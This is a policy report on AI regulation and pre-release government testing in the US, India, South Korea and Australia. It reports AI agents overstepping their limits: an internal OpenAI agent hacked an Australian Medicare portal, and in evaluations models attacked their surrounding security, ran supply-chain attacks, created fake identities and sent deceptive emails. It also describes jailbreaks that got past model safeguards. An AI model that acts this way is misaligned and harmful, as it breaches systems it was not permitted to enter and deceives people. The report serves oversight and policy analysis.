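Companies have been more willing to accept federal rules that replace state laws, and for most of 2026 the bipartisan proposals offered them that exchange. The draft Great American AI Act would have overridden for three years state rules on how developers build models, but not state laws on how people use AI. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), also read the draft as a threat to the three laws, though it noted that the text would give CAISI a basis in statute.

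*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls this bill the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but judges it worse than nothing because it would override state laws. That conclusion depends on what the states would otherwise do. Their current laws contain little that the federal bill lacked, so the loss in 2026 would have been small. The larger loss would have been their freedom to respond to future incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, as California is now considering doing.

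By November the bargain had collapsed. Trahan's revision, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft would all leave stronger state laws in place. Lieu, who is about to join the House Democratic leadership, has said he would reject a federal standard that stops states from setting stricter rules. A federal law would therefore probably add to developers' obligations under California and New York law rather than replace them.

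### The objection of 29 September and the next Congress

None of these bills has become law. On 29 September 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate did not vote on the bill, so it is unclear how many senators supported it. In July, Warner had also introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which Axios said would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

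Wider talks in the Senate had broken down by then. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft under negotiation in mid-September would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

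The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, starting in January. Maria Cantwell, who could now return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan in October for NIST to write safety standards and independent auditors to check that developers meet them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. But a bill also needs President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. With every member voting, Democrats would be about 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate, so any approval requirement will need his support or that of many Republicans like Maloy.

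The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

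## Requirements tried or planned in India, South Korea and Australia

India had something close to an approval requirement for two weeks in March 2024, but the government withdrew it without ever explaining how to apply. South Korea has had a full AI law since January 2026 but has promised not to fine anyone under it for at least a year. Australia's ministers want to require frontier developers to give outside evaluators access to their models, but have not yet published the bill.

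### India's advisory of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to online platforms. Platforms needed the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model, and they had to warn users that its answers might be wrong. The advisory also covered illegal content, bias, threats to elections and the marking of synthetic media. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done.

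The ministry acted quickly for political reasons. About a week earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister, had said the answer broke Indian law. A general election was also weeks away.

The ministry relied on the Information Technology Act of 2000 and rules it had issued under the Act in 2021. Section 79 of the Act protects intermediaries (companies that carry other people's content) from liability for that content as long as they take certain precautions. The ministry could therefore threaten a platform with the loss of this protection. But neither the Act nor the rules required anyone to seek permission before launching software, and an advisory cannot create such a duty. It is also doubtful whether a chatbot's developer counts as an intermediary for the chatbot's own answers,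 since no user wrote them.

The advisory's wording caused as much trouble as its legal basis. "Under-testing" could mean that a model was still being tested or that it had not been tested enough. Every language model makes mistakes, so "unreliable" could cover all of them. The advisory also set no criteria for permission, no deadline for the government's answer and no application procedure.

Founders and investors reacted angrily. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a bad move by India. On 4 March Chandrasekhar replied on social media that only large platforms, not start-ups, needed permission. The advisory itself contained no such exemption, which left start-ups with conflicting guidance.

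On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the 15-day report and the need for permission, so developers could again decide for themselves when a model was ready. The new version kept the warning labels for under-tested models and the paragraphs on illegal content, bias, elections and synthetic media.

Indian policy has since moved further from approval. Government guidelines of November 2025 concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being and relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. India also has an AI Safety Institute, a network of research institutions, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model. In February 2026, two years after the advisory, the ministry made the labelling of synthetic media binding by amending the 2021 rules. It never amended them to require permission for releasing a model.

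### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act concerns support for the industry, such as data centres and training, and only a few articles set safety rules.

Article 32 applies to the largest models, which a government decree defines mainly by training compute. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must send the results to the science minister. Developers can hardly assess a powerful model without testing it, but Article 32 prescribes no particular test or pass mark, and they can release the model without waiting for the minister's opinion. The article is the closest equivalent to the EU's testing duty, but it has no guidance as detailed as the European Code of Practice.

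South Korea's rules for high-impact AI cover uses such as health care, energy, hiring and loans. If a company used Model A, the invented model that is good at hacking, to build a tool that decides which patients a Seoul hospital treats first, it would have to work out in advance whether the tool was high-impact. It could ask the ministry to confirm its answer. If the tool was high-impact, the company would need a risk management plan, a way to explain the tool's decisions as far as technically possible, measures to protect users, human supervision, and records of all these steps.

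The Act's requirements for outside checks are much weaker. A company with a high-impact product need only "endeavour" to assess its effect on people's basic rights and to obtain certification beforehand. Public bodies are supposed to favour products that have had an impact assessment, which gives companies that sell to the state a reason to do one. The Act does not require companies to get approval before release, although a tool like the hospital's might need a licence under separate medical device laws.

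The penalties are small. If the ministry finds a breach of the safety duties, it can order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about what Model A's developer earns in a minute. The Act sets no separate fine for skipping the risk assessment.

The government has put even these fines on hold for a grace period of at least a year, and said that it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. Start-ups had complained that they weren't ready. Shortly before the law took effect, a survey by the industry group Startup Alliance reportedly found that only about 2% of AI start-ups had a plan for complying. Civil society groups objected that the law did too little for people whom AI harms. Both complaints seem fair, because a law can confuse small companies while placing little burden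 on large ones.

### How a break-in changed Australian policy

In September 2024 the Australian government published a voluntary safety standard, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) consulted on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, which would have included testing. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails, and the government moved towards guidance and existing laws (White & Case, *Australian AI Update*). The government also set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI and advise existing regulators (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Keep Australians safe*).

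The second reversal came in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and ministers Ayres and Charlton used *AI in Australia's interests* to announce a set of Australian Standards for AI. The first version concentrated on data centres. According to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026), it would have applied safety duties to companies that trained large models inside Australia, including a duty to report certain AI incidents.

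The Australian government then learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, from the Australian Computer Society (ACS), reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending for OpenAI. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute.

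OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI later apologised for the breach and for its slow response, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. An Australian requirement to test models before release would probably not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had not released the agent. A rule meant to prevent a repeat would have to cover models still in development.

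### The proposal of 10 November 2026

On 8 October Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, explained the government's approach in a speech in Sydney. He thought that voluntary codes weaken when companies compete and that detailed rules become outdated with each generation of models. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, he wanted the state to set a standard for a company's safety process and leave the company to find, test and document its own risks, much as governments regulate workplace safety and banks.

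The plan that ministers announced on 10 November would also let outsiders evaluate the models. It would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, wherever it trains its models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties and many unsettled details. The table adds a few more questions that the ministers' short descriptions leave open.

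| Proposed duty | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|
| Keep security controls in place at all stages of development and deployment | How Australia would check work done abroad |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Which risks count as serious |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | When it happens, how much access evaluators get and how companies' secrets stay safe |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | What counts as an incident, and how many days a company has |
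| Maintain and publish a safety and security framework | Whether breaking its own framework would break the law |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Who updates them, and how much notice companies get |

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The regulator needs legislation before it can be established, though some early reports described it as already established. ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments.

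The duty to allow evaluation would remove the main weakness of a voluntary scheme, which is that developers can refuse. But ministers have not said that evaluators must finish before a release, or that a bad result would stop one. Model A's developer might well comply by giving the Institute access on launch day. Albanese's description of Australia as a "first mover" is also overstated, since the EU already has a testing duty.

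The deadline for reporting incidents will matter a great deal. If the reporting period had started on 12 August, by which time OpenAI had certainly documented the Medicare breach, New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. Under either, the government would have known at least two weeks earlier than it did. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and 12 August. To shorten that delay, the law would have to require companies to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in.

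### Reporting, prosecution and access to the laboratories

On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review of the breach, though it has not released the full report. One recommendation was to consider new crimes, including a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to stop the harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Another was to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses.

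These two ideas conflict. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that expected prosecution would have less reason to search. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a compromise proposed by a parliamentary committee. Under this proposal, regulators could not use information from a compulsory report to punish the company that sent it, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found.

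The committee also recommended that independent evaluators work inside the laboratories with "employee-like access" to systems and activities. They might notice an internal agent attacking a website, whereas a tester who receives a finished model would not. But the leading companies train their models mostly abroad, and few would welcome Australian officials in their San Francisco offices. The committee suggests that these companies could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. That would avoid duplicate testing. It could also mean that a developer that can refuse testing in Britain or the United States might have to accept it from the same testers in order to sell in Australia.

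### Reactions in Australia

OpenAI said it was still studying the proposals and would work with the government on the legislation (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). It had just apologised for hacking a government website, so it was unlikely to criticise the plans publicly. The harder negotiations will be over the definitions and penalties.

Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain by attracting companies to train models there. The government also believes that local training would give it more influence. She has a point, since a regulator can inspect a data centre near Sydney more easily than one in Texas. But a government seeking investment from these companies may hesitate to fine them.

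Several Australian AI experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and how anyone would know they were competent.

Ministers expect to publish more details by the end of 2026 and to introduce the legislation in parliament in 2027. The governing Labor Party has no majority in the Senate, so it will need votes from other parties.

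### Authority, wording and timing

The lack of a statute only partly explains why India's permission rule collapsed. The ministry had also announced no testers, no procedure and no filing number that it could withhold, so companies had nowhere to apply even if they wanted to obey. China's internet regulator has all three, and its approval process has survived even though the regulator also went well beyond its published rules. A law would have given India's rule a firmer legal basis, but officials would still have had to set up a process before they could enforce it.

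Australia's parliament can pass a clear law, but its authority is limited because most of the companies it wants to regulate are overseas. Its strongest threat is to keep a company out of the Australian market. Piper Alderman notes that the committee also heard evidence that foreign governments and suppliers can cut off Australia's access to advanced models. A large developer might withhold a new model for a few months rather than hand over a version without safeguards, and Australian businesses would bear some of the harm.

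Vague wording favours the side more willing to argue about what it means. India's wording favoured officials, who could have called any model unreliable, while Australia's would favour companies. OpenAI, for example, could claim that 29 days was "rapid" for an incident it found among billions of runs. A fixed number of days, starting when the company first has reason to suspect a breach, would leave much less to dispute.

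India's ministry issued its rule within days of an embarrassing chatbot answer and had to rewrite it. South Korea took more than a year between passing its law and applying it, which gave officials time to write the decree and guidance. But AI changes so fast that rules can become outdated during such a delay. South Korea's grace period runs until at least January 2027, and Anthropic's disclosure a month before then has already shown that a model can be at the frontier with less training compute than the decree's threshold. Australia has not yet defined a frontier company, so its drafters can still avoid a definition that depends on compute alone.

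## Giving government testers early access by agreement

Australia wants to require developers to give outside evaluators access to their models. Britain and the United States have tested unreleased models since 2024 without such a law, because the leading companies agreed to give them access. Officials have learned a good deal from the tests, which have also led to some better safeguards. The tests give officials no power over what a company does next, and when the US government wanted that power in June 2026, it used export controls.

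### The agreements and the kinds of access

A voluntary test starts with an agreement between the developer and the government body. The US institute announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as all the major American developers, but that omits Meta.

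In the simplest form of access, testers send the model prompts through an ordinary programming interface and read its answers, as a customer would. For tests of the model's abilities, they often get a version with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI's newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so that officials can use secret material without sending it to a company's servers. Specialists from other agencies may join in, and they give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

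Some outside evaluators have had more than 20 business days to test a model before its release, some less than a week and some none.

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In autumn 2024 US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but they described their work in unusual detail. Their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, covers four domains: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests during a limited period before Anthropic released the model on 22 October.

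Staff first ran the model on a practice set of tasks, read through what it had done, and fixed any prompts or software that were limiting its performance. They then ran the full set. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that this imitates real users, who learn over time how to get the most out of a model. Real users have much longer to learn, so the institutes expected them to find tricks that the testers had missed.

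For many tasks the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with some reasoning and one proposed action, such as a command to run. The software carried out the action in a sealed environment, added the result to the record and sent it all back. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

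On tasks where a user could easily tell whether the model had succeeded, the testers counted a task as solved if the model managed it at least once in a fixed number of attempts. That number matters a lot because a model with a 10% chance per try has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries.

The American testers gave the model 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 13, while the best older model tested for comparison solved 14. For biology, they used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work that PhD-level scientists had also answered. Without extra software, the model scored well below the scientists on everything except reading tables from research papers. With software for analysing genetic data, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, so testing it without the software would have made it look much less capable. The British institute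 kept its biology results private.

Both institutes tested the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past them. Publicly available jailbreaks worked in most of the American tests, and the British testers also routinely got past the safeguards. Anthropic, which alone decided whether to release the model, had these findings before the launch and went ahead. That may have been reasonable, since rival models with similar abilities were already on sale and researchers had found their safeguards just as easy to break.

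The institutes published their results on 19 November, four weeks after customers got the model. They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether the model was safe or fit for release.

### The test of o1

US AISI and UK AISI tested the abilities of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but did not test its safeguards. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, with help on hacking, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with help on biology.

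The version of the model that testers received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They rewrote their prompts and added a simple way for the model to recover from errors, but warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
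| "Apprentice" level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

OpenAI's model solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including three cryptography problems that none of the other models solved.

The other rows show how much scores could change between two tests a few weeks apart. The institutes compared o1 with the upgraded Sonnet and the three models they had earlier compared Sonnet with. None of these four scored above 36% on the British hacking tasks in the Sonnet test, but the best of them scored 46% in the o1 test. The best general reasoning score among the four rose from 47% to 58%. Unless the institutes ran a different selection of models each time, the tasks, the prompts or chance moved some scores by ten points or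 more. A five-point gap would not have been a reliable basis for approving or blocking a model.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document published with the model, mentioned the government tests but left out their results. The institutes published the results on 18 December, 13 days after the model's release.

### Tests published in 2026

UK AISI now publishes test results often, including on American models. Its list of publications shows that it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

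UK AISI's most awkward result for a developer concerned OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two days before launching the model in September, OpenAI described its own tests, which gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, to get into their systems. Both results can be true, because a model may behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. This is a good argument for a second tester, although UK AISI's result appeared 25 days after the launch.

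CAISI's reports from summer 2026 cover Chinese models with public weights. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 8 July, three weeks after the model's release. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as good overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

The two governments worked faster on Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Testing is especially useful before weights are published, because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. But neither government could have made Moonshot wait if the result had been alarming.

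Testing models with reduced safeguards has risks. In cyber tests in July, UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking. It later counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute published an account of the incident and has since tightened security in its test environment.

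### The order of 2 June 2026

CAISI's agreements cover several kinds of risk and have no basis in statute. President Trump's order added a separate arrangement that covers only hacking and gives the NSA the main decision.

Suppose the developer of Model A, the invented model that is good at hacking, wants to give it to a few banks and power companies on 1 October and sell it to everyone on 1 November. The developer may first ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Officials run secret hacking tests, and the NSA director decides after consulting other agencies. If the model is covered, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose the "trusted partners" together. These partners get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool.

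Under the White House order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. For Model A, access could therefore begin on 1 September, two months before the public launch. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that handed the model over on 28 September would still be taking part.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the decision on coverage belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA knows far more about hacking than NIST does, but it is also used to keeping its reasons secret, and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce against the government in court.

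BOL News' *OpenAI to submit future ChatGPT models for US government review* says that an earlier version of the order would have set a longer period, requiring companies to submit models up to 90 days before launch, and that officials changed it after objections from industry and Trump. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns. Trump said he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

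It is less clear when the review period was cut from 90 days to 30. BGR calls the signed order a scaled-back version of the rejected draft, whereas *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found it nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Both could be right if the length of the review was one of the few changes. Ninety days would have been a long wait for companies that now release several models a year. Thirty days is still longer than some outside evaluators have had, although a developer can offer much less.

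### The framework that nobody outside may read

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

The best public account of the framework's contents is *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources and other press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, though one source said officials had not clearly defined either phrase. Officials from several agencies review the models in high-security environments that log all access in detail.

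Companies were reportedly told to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testers then see the model customers will get, which avoids the trouble they had with the early version of o1. But if they find a serious flaw, the developer has at most a few weeks to fix it before the planned launch, and both sides will be under pressure to call the flaw minor.

Another reported rule would limit employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan reads this as applying to the developer's own staff, which would make it a rare American restriction on internal deployment. It could also apply to government staff, since the order calls for protection against insider risks when officials handle a company's model. The rule's text is needed to tell which is meant.

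The framework seems to leave out open-weight models. In July UK AISI found that recent open models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Trusted partners therefore have only a few months to fix their systems before models with similar abilities become free to download. Some developers of open models also worry that customers will prefer closed products that look "government-approved".

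People who agree on little else want the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, says a rulebook known only to the companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

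Keeping the hacking benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to rules about which companies are covered, how long a review lasts or what officials may do with a bad result. The order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

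OpenAI's Astra was the first model publicly known to have been reviewed after the framework was finished. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed the review, said it was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." He called the process productive. Most of what the public knows comes from Altman's remarks, because neither side has to publish the results or say whether a company took part.

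### What happens if a developer declines, or a model does badly

Like any voluntary scheme, the order sets no penalty for a developer that declines a test or ignores a bad result. Officials can still test the model once it is on sale, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and publish what they find.

Companies have reason to worry about refusing, because the government has other powers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, three days after it went on sale, along with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says it then gave the same job to older and weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and every one could write the same demonstration.

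If that is right, a government order took a model off the market worldwide over something that much cheaper models could do. The institutes routinely compared new models with older ones in 2024, and a similar comparison would probably have shown this within days. The government may have had other reasons, but it has not published the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that the decision had gone through no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026).

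Government testers then helped to end the ban. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff during tests, and computing power.

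The ban followed a report by Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, and came after the release, so it isn't an example of a voluntary test stopping a release. The launch of GPT-5.6 is a closer example. OpenAI showed the White House the model's abilities in advance, and two White House offices then asked the company to give it only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time that the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", but OpenAI complied. The wider release came on 9 July, two weeks after the request became public. The government relied on OpenAI's cooperation, although the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

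The best evidence that a test changed a product comes from work on the filters for Anthropic's models. CAISI and UK AISI each tried to break several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that their findings helped the company strengthen its defences. Developers can act on such findings quickly, since repairing a filter costs much less than postponing a launch.

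OpenAI delayed Astra mostly on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. It had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. At launch, it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI credits its own evaluations for these decisions. It also credited internal tests when it delayed the next version, Astra 6.1, on the day UK AISI published its worrying result about Astra.

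No published account describes a developer abandoning a model because of a voluntary government test. There may be some cases among CAISI's 40 or more evaluations, most of which remain private, but companies have little reason to publicize such a result.

### British access and the promised law

The British scheme began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading AI companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release. The UK's AI Safety Institute said in February 2024 that such testing had begun, but in April Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not given it access to unreleased models.

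Access soon improved, though outsiders couldn't tell by how much. In June 2024 UK AISI tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the American institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argued that this access was probably shallow, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. It contrasted Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence, but the complaint was fair, since testers who can't get past a model's refusals learn little about its abilities.

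By the end of 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its access is not limited to finished models. It tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and in 2026 it began attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents internally. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

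All of this still depends on the companies' consent. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers. The government then repeatedly postponed the bill.

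The early reports of withheld access support such a law, though the institute's work since then makes it look less urgent. The law would matter most for a new developer that has no agreement, or an established one that falls behind its rivals and decides it doesn't have time for testing. It could also set a minimum testing period. At present, a company that gives the institute three days with a model before launch does so voluntarily.

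## Checking whether companies keep their promises to test

Besides their agreements with government testers, the leading AI companies have made three sets of public promises related to testing. Nobody can fine a company for breaking them, so researchers, journalists and campaigners have been checking whether companies keep them. They have found that the biggest developers usually publish test results and bring in outside testers, but that some important models were released without a safety report and four companies weakened their pledges to stop if a model became too dangerous.

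### What the companies promised

In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies agreed to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models for risks such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. They also agreed to publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests. President Trump later revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew these commitments.

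The promises covered fewer models than the publicity suggested. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the first version applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company whose new model only matched its rivals' could launch it untested without breaking its word. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

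In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the framework had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a risk "intolerable". The company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. Signatories also promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to say whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped with testing.

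The Seoul pledge is the strongest of the three because it covers what a company does after a bad test result. However, each company sets its own thresholds, as under California's law.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a single page, signed by the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, are not among the six. The accord describes four layers of control:

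1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems they should not enter.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
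4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord does not commit companies to finishing particular tests before a release. Its main verb is "should", as Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, and the text adds only that it "may make sense to codify" the steps later. It has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

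Still, the third layer was a change for the administration. Officials had distrusted outside evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often want to slow AI development, and David Sacks had dismissed the evaluators' work as "pseudoscience". The third layer changes less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already committed to independent evaluators.

### What an outsider can look for

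People outside a company can compare its documents and dates, though they can't watch it run its tests. Suppose the developer of Model A, the invented model that is good at hacking, has signed the Seoul commitments and puts the model on sale on 1 November. A researcher checking on the company would look for its safety framework and see whether it names a level of hacking ability that would stop a launch. She would then look for the model card (also called a system card), which describes the model and the developer's tests. If the card comes out in January, customers will have used the model for at least two months without it.

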